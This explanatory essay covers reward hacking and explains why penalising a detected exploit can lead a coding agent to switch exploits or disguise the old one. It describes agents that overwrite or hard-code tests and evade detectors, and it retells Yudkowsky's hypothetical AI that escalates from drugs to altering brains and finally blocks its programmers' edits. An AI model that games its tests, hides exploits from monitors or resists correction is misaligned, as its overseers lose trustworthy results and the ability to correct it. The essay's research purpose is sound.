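# Why penalising a known bad action can displace misbehaviour instead of removing it

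## Rewards, proxies and penalties

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score without achieving what its designers wanted the score to measure. Designers who notice this often add a penalty that subtracts points whenever the system repeats the behaviour. The system may then do the task as they intended, but it may also find another unwanted way to earn the same score, or continue the old behaviour in a form that escapes notice.

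A company might train a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, on practice problems that come with tests. The tests run the agent's program on a few inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers, and the agent earns a point when they pass. After some training, the agent learns to overwrite the tests with ones that always pass, so it earns the point whatever its program does. The developers notice and subtract points for overwriting. The agent stops overwriting the tests, but now writes a program that recognises each test input and returns the correct output for it. The tests pass, but the program doesn't work out the answers and is useless on any other input.

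Both tricks occur in real training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built an environment for each in *SimHack*, a study of when such behaviour comes to dominate a training run. In the first, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but does not show the function, and a model can write its own function of that name, which the environment then runs. In the second, the prompt shows some example tests, and a model can hard-code the outputs for them. Each environment involves only one of the tricks, whereas the coding agent in the story moves from one to the other after a penalty.

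### The score and the goal behind it

The company in the example uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase its reward, a number it receives after acting. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a household robot that gains reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, which usually gives a probability for each action in each situation. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from reading the problem to submitting the program. The developers collect many rollouts, score them, and adjust the policy to make whatever the agent did in the high-scoring ones more likely.

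The label "reward-driven agent" covers two kinds of system. Some calculate which available action would earn the most reward and take it. Others, like the coding agent, follow tendencies that past rewards have shaped, and they need not represent the reward at all. An argument about the first kind does not necessarily apply to the second, though the word "reward" makes the two easy to confuse.

The company's true objective is programs that work. Nobody can measure this in full, since a working program has to handle inputs that no one has thought of yet. So the company rewards something it can measure, passing the tests, and hopes that programs that pass also work. This measurable stand-in is the proxy reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives other examples, such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and benchmark scores as a proxy for competence. The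 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy optimises the reward the designer implemented, regardless of what the designer intended.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy reward, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. A working program scores 1 on each, so the gap is 0. A useless program that passes because the agent overwrote the tests or hard-coded the outputs scores 0 on the true objective and 1 on the proxy, so the gap is −1. Wang and colleagues stress that a proxy gives the same score to quite different behaviours. The coding agent can get the top proxy score in at least three ways, and the company wants only one of them, the working program. A penalty on overwriting the tests lowers the score for that behaviour but not for hard-coding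 the outputs.

The reward in Deng and colleagues' environments illustrates this. A rollout earns half a point if the program compiles and three points if it passes either the full set of tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposes, so a program that passes only the weaker check earns as much as one that passes the full set.

An exploit is a strategy that earns a high proxy reward without achieving the true objective, whereas an honest strategy earns its reward by doing the task as the designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming", from their title *Specification gaming*, for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome. They compare it to a student copying another student's homework. An exploit need not involve tampering or code. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for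 how little clutter is visible, so it hides things in the wrong cabinets.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking precisely enough to count instances of it. The model is given an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle comes as two files, one that states the problem and one that tests the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True". The true reward is 1 if the model's expression equals the original target and uses each original number exactly once. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a reward hack. Even this small setting offers more than one exploit, since the model can rewrite the test or change the target to a number it can reach.

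Hack counts depend partly on how researchers classify one borderline case. Suppose the coding agent writes a correct program but also overwrites the tests. Khalifa and colleagues' definition excludes this case because the true reward is 1. Deng and colleagues count it as a hack if the replacement tests are weaker than the real ones, because they think the model has shown an intent to hack. The narrower definition better suits a question about lost objectives, but a detector that looks for tampering will also flag some rollouts in which the company got the program it wanted.

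### Four kinds of patch

A patch is any change designers make to stop a known exploit. Four kinds are worth distinguishing because they affect the agent's options differently.

A penalty leaves the act possible and makes it cost something. It needs a detector, which is the rule, program or model that decides whether the unwanted behaviour has occurred, and it needs a price. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, write theirs as a formula:

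training reward = proxy reward − λ × (number of listed behaviours that the judge finds)

Their proxy reward comes from a model that predicts which responses people would prefer. The judge, a separate language model, reads each response and returns 1 or 0 for every behaviour on a list, and λ is the penalty for each. At the coding company, the detector could be a script that searches the agent's program for a function named run_tests. The penalty depends on what the script detects, so if the agent overwrites the tests in a way the script does not recognise, it is not penalised.

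A block makes the act impossible, and a standard way to do this in reinforcement learning is action masking. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) explains that the policy computes a number for each action and converts these numbers into probabilities, and that the mask makes a forbidden action's probability effectively zero by replacing its number with a very large negative one. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) contrasts masking with the common practice of giving a negative reward for the forbidden action. A penalised agent has to try the action and lose points before it learns to avoid it, whereas a masked agent never tries it. Masking works well when someone can list the forbidden actions, as in a board game, but a coding agent can overwrite a test with any of countless pieces of text,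 so its developers would more likely make the test files read-only.

The developers can also repair the environment so that the act no longer raises the score. They might run the tests from a clean copy, in a separate process that the agent's program cannot reach. The agent could then define run_tests in any way without affecting its score. Developers often combine repairs with blocks. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that models retrieved reference solutions from the stored history of a code project and from leftover copies in build folders and package caches. The developers removed the leaks they had identified, which is a repair, and protected the test files against tampering, which is a block. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes a similar mixture of clean-up and access restrictions, with a second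 agent that searches the prepared environments for anything the developers missed.

Finally, designers can change what they reward. The coding company could add tests with inputs that the agent never sees, and a program with hard-coded outputs would fail them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts a new test as a repair only if the correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it. *SpecBench* (2026) uses a related division for measurement, with validation tests as the proxy and held-out tests as the true objective. If a company rewarded its agent on the held-out tests, those would become a proxy too. They would be a better one, because unseen tests are harder to pass without a working program, but they would still cover only some of the inputs that matter.

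These kinds of patch can overlap, since a new test changes both the environment and the reward. A patch's kind matters less than how much of the proxy gap it closes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) distinguishes constraints that patch the visible expression of an exploit from repairs to the reward function itself. Any kind of patch can address only the visible expression. For example, read-only test files and a clean copy of the tests both prevent overwriting, but a program with hard-coded outputs still earns the full point in either case.

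The claim that penalising a known bad action can displace misbehaviour concerns penalties first of all. A penalty changes the pay for one act, as one detector recognises it, and leaves the pay for everything else as it was. Blocks and narrow repairs share the second half of that description, so what happens after them is evidence on whether another exploit takes over. They tell us less about hiding, because in most of them no detector sets the reward. (A block that works by recognising forbidden commands is an exception. It contains a detector, and an agent may find a command that the detector does not know.)

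Developers may have a practical reason to use a penalty even though a better reward goes closer to the root of the problem. Deng and colleagues note that reward hacking in coding is often easy to detect but hard to prevent, because closing every loophole in advance gets harder as training environments grow more complex. A penalty only requires developers to recognise the act when they see it. However, *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* recommends using good detection to find flaws in the environment and patch them in ways that generalise, rather than training directly against a signal that may prove fragile.

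### Displacement, removal and partial reduction

Displacement is misbehaviour that continues after a patch, and it takes two forms. In substitution, the agent switches to another exploit. For example, it stops overwriting tests and hard-codes the outputs instead. In concealment, it keeps using the same exploit in a form the detector misses. The coding agent might join two halves of the name run_tests while its program runs, so that a script searching for the whole name doesn't find it. Deng and colleagues name concealment as the main risk of putting a hack detector into the reward, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also warns of "evasive behavior".

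It is not always clear whether a replacement is a new exploit or the old one in disguise. Suppose the agent leaves the tests alone but redefines equality in the programming language, so that every comparison in the tests comes out true. One could call that either. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* takes its title from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a replacement that differs from the banned strategy just enough to escape the ban. The label doesn't affect a count of total misbehaviour, but it does matter for the choice of remedy. A better detector of overwriting can catch disguised overwriting, but no detector of overwriting will catch a program that never touches the tests.

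The alternatives to displacement are removal, in which the agent stops using exploits altogether, and partial reduction, in which it uses them less often. Invented figures make the comparison concrete. Suppose that without a penalty the coding agent overwrites the tests in 60 of every 100 rollouts and uses no other exploit. Training with the penalty might then end in any of these ways:

| Outcome | Overwriting that the detector reports | Overwriting that it misses | Hard-coded outputs | All exploits |
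|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial reduction | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Full substitution | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Full concealment | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A mixture | 0 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The developers who wrote the detector see only its column, which is zero after removal, full substitution or full concealment. Displacement and reduction can also occur together. In the mixture row, the agent has displaced 25 exploits, but the company is still better off by 35.

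The total number of exploits does not show what the agent does in place of the exploits that disappear. Deng and colleagues sort rollouts into correct, hacking and other, where "other" includes wrong answers and programs that fail to run. A penalty can move rollouts from hacking to "other" without producing any more working programs. The total also counts every exploit equally, so it can fall while the harm rises if the replacement exploits do more damage than the originals.

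One clear case would establish that a penalty *can* displace misbehaviour, but it is more useful to know when penalising one known form of misbehaviour reduces the total. Let a be the share of rollouts in which the agent uses the penalised exploit, detected or not, and let b be the share in which it uses only other exploits. Total misbehaviour is a + b. The penalty lowers the total exactly when it lowers a by more than it raises b. Both changes are differences between training with the penalty and the same training without it. Comparing the agent before and after the penalty can mislead, because with further training the agent may learn to hard-code outputs whether or not it has been penalised for overwriting tests.

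## What a penalty does to the agent's best strategy

A penalty lowers the pay for one strategy, and the agent's response depends on what its other strategies pay. The easiest case is an agent that works out which strategy earns the most on average and always uses that one. Let R(x) be the proxy reward for strategy x, d(x) the chance that the detector fires when the agent uses x, and λ the size of the penalty. The agent picks the strategy with the highest value of

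net reward = R(x) − λd(x)

The coding agent is again the example, with invented figures. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, because the agent solves only some of the problems. Overwriting the tests earns 1.0. Hard-coding the outputs earns 0.95, because the agent sometimes copies an output wrongly. Without a penalty, the agent overwrites the tests.

### Honest work has to beat every exploit

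Suppose the company's detector fires whenever the agent overwrites the tests and never otherwise. Overwriting beats honest work by 0.4, so the company sets λ a little higher, at 0.5. Overwriting now nets 0.5 and honest work still nets 0.6. But hard-coding nets 0.95, so the agent hard-codes the outputs.

The company compared honest work with only one rival. A penalty removes misbehaviour from this kind of agent only if, for every exploit x that the agent could use,

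R(honest) − λd(honest) ≥ R(x) − λd(x)

If the two sides are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer either strategy, so a careful designer would want a margin. The condition includes exploits the designers have never seen, if the agent can find them.

For an exploit that the detector never reports, d(x) = 0 and the net reward is R(x), whatever λ is. The company can raise the penalty from 0.5 to 500 and hard-coding will still net 0.95. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding and repairing flaws in learned rewards, gives the practical example of length penalties, which address wordy answers but miss models that game their tests.

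The agent also abandons the penalised exploit long before honest work becomes its best option. Hard-coding earns only 0.05 less reward than overwriting, so any λ above 0.05 makes the agent switch to hard-coding. At λ = 0.06 the detector finds nothing, even though overwriting would still earn 0.34 more than honest work. When a known exploit disappears after a penalty, developers can conclude only that another strategy now earns more reward.

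Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees with several tasks shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. A penalty pushes misconduct the other way, towards whatever nobody measures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws on the 1991 result and concludes that reward hacking is inevitable when the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation. But a penalty fails to remove misbehaviour only if some exploit nets more reward than honest work. A coding agent that solved 96% of its problems would earn more from honest work than from hard-coding, even though no detector looked for hard-coding.

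### Detectors that miss and detectors that misfire

Few detectors catch everything. If the company's detector catches overwriting only 5% of the time, the average penalty for overwriting is 0.05λ, which has to outweigh an advantage of 0.4. So λ must exceed 0.4/0.05 = 8, eight times the highest reward the agent can earn.

The economics of crime uses the same arithmetic. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) credits Becker (1968) with the premise that a larger penalty should reduce offences. It calculates the chance of detection needed to deter an agent by dividing the gain from the offence by the penalty, which here gives 0.4/8, or 5%. In some of the monitoring regimes it models, however, a larger penalty doesn't reduce offences, because whoever does the monitoring monitors less in response. If the coding company doubled λ to 16 and then ran its detector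 on half as many rollouts, the expected penalty would stay the same.

A large λ also magnifies the cost of false alarms. A script that looks for a function named run_tests will fire on an honest program whose author included some tests under that name. Let f be the rate at which the detector fires on honest work, and write d for the rate at which it catches overwriting. Honest work then nets 0.6 − λf and overwriting nets 1.0 − λd, so honest work wins only if

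λ(d − f) ≥ 0.4

As f approaches d, the necessary penalty grows without limit. When f is equal to d or larger, no penalty meets the condition, and if f is larger, raising λ makes overwriting relatively more attractive. These illustrative figures keep d at 5%:

| False-alarm rate f | Smallest λ at which honest work matches overwriting | Net reward of honest work at that λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0.60 |
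| 1% | 10 | 0.50 |
| 3% | 20 | 0.00 |
| 4% | 40 | −1.00 |
| 5% or more | none | – |

The last column matters because the agent can also submit an empty program, which earns 0 and sets off no alarm. Once f exceeds 3%, any penalty large enough to deter overwriting also makes honest work earn less than 0. Leaving hard-coding aside, the agent's best choice is then the empty program, so the company loses the honest work as well as the exploit. For this reason, *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses a detector's score as a penalty for a coding model, checks both whether the model cheats less and whether it still produces honest, correct solutions.

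For the company's detector, d − f is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use this index to study a grader that sometimes rewards wrong solutions and sometimes fails to reward correct ones. In their model, training reduces the share of wrong solutions if the index is positive, leaves it unchanged if the index is zero, and increases it if the index is negative. When they trained a small language model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, accuracy switched from rising to falling at an index of about zero, as predicted.

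In their model, the grader supplies the whole reward, so a grader that is better than chance is enough, given enough training. But a penalty has to overcome an advantage that the exploit already has, so a detector that is better than chance may not be enough. The size of λ(d − f) matters as well as its sign. Their model also gives every wrong solution to a problem the same chance of a reward, whereas an exploit is a wrong solution that passes nearly every time.

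If designers don't know d, they can't calculate λ in advance. One method that Beigi and colleagues propose adjusts λ automatically, raising it while measured hacking is above a ceiling and lowering it once measured hacking is below. With a detector that catches 5% of overwriting and none of the hard-coding, a rule like this would raise λ to about 1. At that point overwriting nets 0.95, so the agent switches to hard-coding. Measured hacking then drops to zero, so λ would never reach 8.

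### Agents that mix strategies

An agent that always takes the best-paid option is a useful extreme, but developers often train language models in a way that favours a mixture. The method, KL-regularised reinforcement learning, rewards the model for its score and charges it for moving away from the model it started as. The objective is

average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective gives each output x a probability proportional to

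p(x)exp(R(x)/β)

where p(x) is its probability under the starting policy.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. Write π(x) for the new probability of x, and require these probabilities to add up to 1. Differentiating the objective with respect to π(x) and setting the result to zero gives

R(x) − β(log(π(x)/p(x)) + 1) + c = 0

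where c is the same for every x. It follows that log π(x) equals log p(x) + R(x)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. So the new policy is the old one, tilted towards whatever earns more.

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the distribution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived the same form in 2005 and 2007, before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check such as a set of tests (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026), so it also applies to the coding agent.

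A penalty changes the reward from R(x) to R(x) − λd(x). The formula also applies to whole strategies instead of single programs if all the programs within a strategy earn the same net reward. The strategy's probability is then the sum of its programs' probabilities.

### Where the probability goes

Suppose β is 0.1 and, before training, the agent works honestly in 90% of rollouts, overwrites the tests in 5% and hard-codes the outputs in 5%. The rewards are the same as before, and all these numbers are illustrative. The formula gives honest work a weight of 0.90 × e⁶, or about 363. Overwriting gets 0.05 × e¹⁰, about 1,101, and hard-coding gets 0.05 × e⁹·⁵, about 668. Without a penalty, each strategy's share is its weight divided by the total.

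Now the company subtracts 1 for overwriting, using a detector that catches every case and flags nothing else. The net reward for overwriting falls to 0, and its weight falls to 0.05.

| Strategy | Starting probability | Proxy reward | Share without penalty | Share with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.90 | 0.60 | 17% | 35% |
| Overwriting tests | 0.05 | 1.00 | 52% | 0% |
| Hard-coding outputs | 0.05 | 0.95 | 31% | 65% |
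| Both exploits | 0.10 | – | 83% | 65% |

The agent now almost never uses the known exploit, but it still misbehaves in nearly two-thirds of its rollouts. Because the penalty left the weights of honest work and hard-coding unchanged, the freed probability was split between them in proportion to their existing shares. Hard-coding was nearly twice as common as honest work, so it gained about 33 of the 52 percentage points and honest work gained about 18.

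Blocking the action would have the same effect. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. A block can set the probability of cursing to zero and multiply the probability of all other text by the same factor. This helps preserve fluency, which is their concern, but if some of the other text is also undesirable, the block makes that text more likely too.

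The zero in the table is rounded, and overwriting still occurs in about 1 rollout in 20,000. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under this kind of objective, every option with a positive starting probability keeps a positive share. Raising the penalty would make overwriting rarer, but hard-coding would stay at 65% because it never incurs the penalty.

Still, the penalty reduces the total share of exploits by 18 percentage points. In this model, a penalty that never falls on honest work always reduces that share, because some of the probability taken from the penalised exploit always goes to honest work. An agent that strictly maximised its net reward would have switched from always overwriting to always hard-coding, with no improvement.

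The parameter β connects these two kinds of agent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the limits: with a very large β the policy stays close to where it started, and as β approaches zero it concentrates on the highest-paid of the options that the starting policy could produce. Repeating the example with other values of β, and the same penalty of 1, gives these illustrative totals:

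| β | Exploits without penalty | Exploits with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Strict maximiser | 100% | 100% |

So the harder the training pushes towards reward, the closer the outcome comes to full substitution.

A less reliable detector makes surprisingly little difference, as long as it doesn't penalise honest work. With λ = 8 and the detector that catches overwriting 5% of the time, overwriting nets 0.6, the same as honest work. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training of this kind doesn't change the relative probabilities of two outputs with equal rewards. Honest work therefore stays 18 times as common as overwriting, as it was at the start. Overwriting falls to about 2% of rollouts, and the two exploits together account for about 65%, much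 as they did with the perfect detector.

False alarms can reverse the improvement. Suppose the same detector also fires on 2% of honest programs, perhaps because they sometimes contain their own tests, but never on hard-coded ones. At λ = 8, the penalty lowers the average reward for honest work by 0.16, and honest work falls to about 10% of rollouts. The two exploits make up the other 90%, compared with 83% with no penalty, even though the detector is more than twice as likely to fire on overwriting as on honest work. If the detector also fired on 2% of hard-coded programs, the false alarms would not change the balance between hard-coding and honest work, and the exploits' combined share would stay close to 65%.

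Harm can also rise while total misbehaviour falls. In the main example, with 52% test overwriting and 31% hard-coding before the penalty and 65% hard-coding after it, the company ends up worse off if a hard-coded program does more than about one and a half times as much harm as an overwritten test. This is plausible because someone who reads the submission may notice a rewritten test file sooner than a program that returns memorised answers.

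### When the substitute starts out rare

In a variant of the example, the agent hard-codes outputs in only 0.05% of rollouts before training and works honestly in 94.95%. Everything else is unchanged, including the penalty of 1 and the perfect detector, and the figures are again illustrative.

| Strategy | Starting probability | Proxy reward | Share without penalty | Share with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
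| Honest work | 0.9495 | 0.60 | 26% | 98% |
| Overwriting tests | 0.05 | 1.00 | 74% | 0% |
| Hard-coding outputs | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Both exploits | 0.0505 | – | 74% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues call ad-hoc patches insufficient, and the first example supports that claim. In the second example, the same penalty on the same exploit almost removes misbehaviour, even though hard-coding still earns as much reward as before and the detector still can't detect it.

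Hard-coding nevertheless became almost four times as common after the penalty, whereas in the first example it only doubled. Redistributing the freed probability multiplies the shares of all the remaining strategies by the same factor, so one small exploit can rise steeply even when total misbehaviour falls a lot. Someone who tracked only hard-coding would wrongly conclude that the second penalty had backfired worse than the first.

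What decides the outcome is the ratio of hard-coding to honest work:

(starting probability of hard-coding / starting probability of honest work) × exp((0.95 − 0.6)/β)

With β = 0.1, the second factor is about 33, so hard-coding becomes more likely than honest work if its starting probability is more than about 1/33 of honest work's. GX-Chen and colleagues make the more general point that linear differences in reward produce exponential differences in probability.

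The substitute may later become easier for an agent to reach. A more capable successor may recognise test inputs more readily, new prompts may show more of the tests, or training can make a rare strategy more common. If the starting probability of hard-coding rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, its share after the penalty rises from 2% to about 15%. The share reaches half at a starting probability of 2.8%, and 65% at 5%, as in the first example, even though the penalty on overwriting remains just as effective.

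Repeated training can have this effect even if nothing else changes. Suppose the company takes the agent from the second example, which hard-codes in 2% of rollouts, and uses it as the starting policy for another round with the same rewards, penalty and β. Each round multiplies the ratio of hard-coding to honest work by 33, so hard-coding reaches about 37% of rollouts after the second round and 95% after the third. A company that checked for displacement only after the first round would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

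This growth happens only if the agent starts with some chance of hard-coding and hard-coding earns more reward than honest work. Rad and colleagues find that this kind of training can't create a strategy whose starting probability is exactly zero. If both strategies earned a reward of 0.6, the factor of 33 would become 1, and hard-coding that started out rare would stay rare however many rounds the company ran.

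## Why the replacement may resemble the banned action

The coding agent in the worked examples switched from overwriting to hard-coding because hard-coding earned almost as much, and the calculation did not depend on how similar the two tricks were. Yudkowsky goes further in his argument about the nearest unblocked strategy, where he expects the replacement to resemble the banned action. If he is right, developers have some idea where to look for the next exploit.

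### An AI told to make people happy

Yudkowsky set out the argument on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) dates his article to 2015. *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, which introduces a later collection of the site's articles, dates those articles to about 2015 to 2017. Yudkowsky probably added the argument's preconditions after the first version, since he promised in a comment to add them.

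In his imaginary case, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, defined over the states of human brains. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers make it more capable, and it begins planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 units of utility for any event that counts as the AI administering heroin. The AI becomes slightly more capable and turns to cocaine. The story continues in the same way:

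| What the programmers penalise next | What the AI then plans |
|---|---|
| Every drug on the current list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a happiness drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate system to administer heroin |
| Machines in general forcing heroin on people | Paying humans to administer it |
| Anyone giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily |
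| AIs persuading humans to use drugs | Helping landladies again, and later altering human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates |

By the last step the AI is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it, so they cannot add another penalty.

Each replacement keeps most of the previous plan. The cocaine plan changes only the drug, the separate system changes only who administers it, and the advertising changes only whether people consent. The programmers in the story can see the AI's plans before it acts, and for most of the story it neither deceives them nor resists their edits. Real programmers might lack these advantages. Yudkowsky accepts that the story might not end fatally if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users and kept letting them change its goal, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

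In the general form of the argument, the AI in round i maximises a utility function Uᵢ and arrives at a plan Xᵢ that the programmers don't want. They add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives a new utility function Uᵢ₊₁, and the AI settles on an acceptable plan. When its options later widen, the best plan under Uᵢ₊₁ becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ but differs just enough to avoid Pᵢ.

The penalty seems to work until the AI can obtain cocaine. Suppose that jokes are worth 1 unit to the AI, heroin 10 and cocaine 9. The penalty lowers heroin to −90, so the AI goes back to telling jokes, as the programmers hoped. But it tells jokes only because nothing better is available, and it will stop once it can obtain cocaine. The programmers have seen only how the AI behaves with the options it had at the time. The coding agent's developers were falsely reassured in the same way when it rarely hard-coded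 at first, although there the substitute was available from the start and only became more common.

### The three preconditions

Yudkowsky lists three conditions under which he thinks designers should foresee this problem. The first is that the AI searches for whatever achieves its goal. He mainly has in mind a consequentialist, an agent that selects actions for their consequences, but any search meets the condition if the criterion that promoted the banned action X would also promote a similar action X′. A script that copies a file from a fixed folder doesn't meet it. If the script's owner blocks the folder, the script fails because it can't search for another way to get the file. An agent that selects actions for their effect on the score does search for alternatives, and a training process that reinforces whatever scored well does too, but more slowly.

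The second condition is that the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant alternatives to X. Yudkowsky contrasts this with tic-tac-toe. If an agent's utility function penalises playing in the centre, the agent's designers can check the other eight squares and confirm that none works almost like the centre while falling outside the definition of "centre". But nobody can check every chemical that might make people euphoric, or every piece of text that a coding agent could submit.

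The third condition is that the designers can't completely specify what they value. They have no exact check for goals like "make people happy" or "write programs that work". They do have one for chess. Human players can't identify every winning move, but a chess program can check exactly whether it has won, so its designers don't need a list of forbidden moves. A move that leads to checkmate by an unfamiliar route is still a good move. Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles are similar, since a short program can compute the true reward. If designers trained the model on that reward, and it couldn't interfere with the program, they wouldn't need to ban particular tricks.

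Yudkowsky adds a case in which chess does go wrong. An early, badly designed program keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. The rules of chess still define winning exactly, but the program chooses moves by a different, faulty criterion, which the ban leaves in place. So the third condition is about the criterion that guides the search, because an exact definition of success isn't enough if the agent pursues something else.

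All three conditions can hold without displacement, because honest work may still yield more reward than every remaining exploit. But the conditions make it hard for designers to be sure of this.

### Two claims that can come apart

The argument claims that after a ban another bad strategy will get the highest reward, and that this strategy will resemble the banned one. Maximisation alone supports only the first claim, since the remaining strategy with the highest reward might be nothing like the banned one. The second claim needs a further reason to expect that strategies similar to the banned one will also get high reward.

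One reason the replacement may resemble the banned action is that both can lead to the reward by the same causal route. Heroin and cocaine both produce intense pleasure in the brain, and the AI's goal concerns brain states, so a drug that produces nearly the same state achieves the goal nearly as well. Paying a person to inject the heroin also works, because it changes who gives the injection but nothing that happens afterwards.

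This reason can be made exact. Let a distance measure how differently two strategies work, and suppose that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The banned strategy X was the agent's first choice, so no other strategy earns more than R(X). If the ban leaves open a neighbour at distance δ from X, that neighbour earns at least

R(X) − Lδ

A dissimilar strategy can beat this neighbour only if its reward falls between R(X) − Lδ and R(X), a range that shrinks as the ban gets narrower.

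For the coding agent, overwriting the tests earned 1.0, hard-coding 0.95 and honest work 0.6. Suppose L is 0.5, another invented figure. A ban that recognises only the function name run_tests might leave a disguised form of overwriting at a distance of 0.04. This would earn at least 0.98, so the agent would prefer it to hard-coding. If a broader ban pushed the nearest variant out to a distance of 0.2, that variant would be guaranteed only 0.90, and the agent might prefer hard-coding. At a distance of 1, the guarantee falls to 0.5. If the variant earned no more than that and hard-coding were unavailable, the agent would choose honest work, which earns more.

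The calculation depends on choosing a suitable measure of distance. Similarity of wording is a poor guide to reward, because two programs that differ by one character can earn 1 and 0 if one of them fails to run. Similarity of mechanism is a better guide, but people can disagree about which mechanisms are similar. Overwriting and hard-coding look unrelated in one respect, since only overwriting changes the tests. They look similar in that both make the tests pass without solving the problem, but by that standard every exploit of the tests resembles every other. The second claim is therefore too easy to confirm unless someone defines similarity beforehand.

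The other reason the replacement may resemble the banned action is that the agent searches in small steps. Suppose an agent tries slight changes to its current strategy and keeps any that raise its net reward. After a ban, it starts from the banned strategy and may settle on a close variant, even if a completely different exploit would earn more reward, because it never gets far enough to try that exploit. This resemblance depends on where the search starts, while resemblance from a shared route depends on what the strategies earn.

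A dissimilar substitute is more likely when neither reason applies. If the coding company makes the test files read-only, it may disable every form of overwriting, so any remaining exploit must work differently. An agent that compares widely different strategies will also switch to an exploit unlike the banned one if it earns slightly more reward. A new capability can have the same effect by giving the agent an option unlike any it had before. Developers who searched only for variants of the last exploit would miss these substitutes.

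### Would anyone build such a system?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted the reasoning but doubted its relevance. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise X while ruling out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because such a design "looks totally doomed". He argued that if people want something they can't define explicitly, they will have to build a system that doesn't maximise any explicitly defined quantity. He saw "do X but not Y" as one of many makeshift proxies for human values, and didn't find the others promising either. When AI researchers say that the nearest unblocked strategy isn't a problem, they may mean that advanced systems won't be the kind of agent that has this problem.

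Yudkowsky thought the disagreement was about whether the advanced agents that matter will be consequentialists, or will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected that they would. He supposed Christiano would point to approval agents, which choose the action a human overseer would rate most highly, as an exception. He answered that these too would turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the architecture in more detail. An agent that searches thousands of actions for the one with the highest predicted approval could find an action that only seems good to the overseer, and banning that action would leave similar ones available.

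Developers have since built systems of roughly the kind Christiano thought unlikely. The reward that Baldo and colleagues use, which penalises each listed behaviour, has almost exactly the form he described. This is evidence against his forecast if it covers language models in general. But he was discussing designs for safely aligned AI, and a developer can use a makeshift penalty on a current model without believing that it would control a much more capable one. His objection also doesn't dispute the mechanism, since he and Yudkowsky agreed about what would happen to an agent that did maximise an explicit goal with exclusions.

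### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested keeping the patches but having the AI treat them as examples and infer the general restriction behind them. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes its work and knocks over a white vase, so its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. After a few more colours, an observer would understand what the owners want. Armstrong noted that even a single patch already requires some generalisation, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light.

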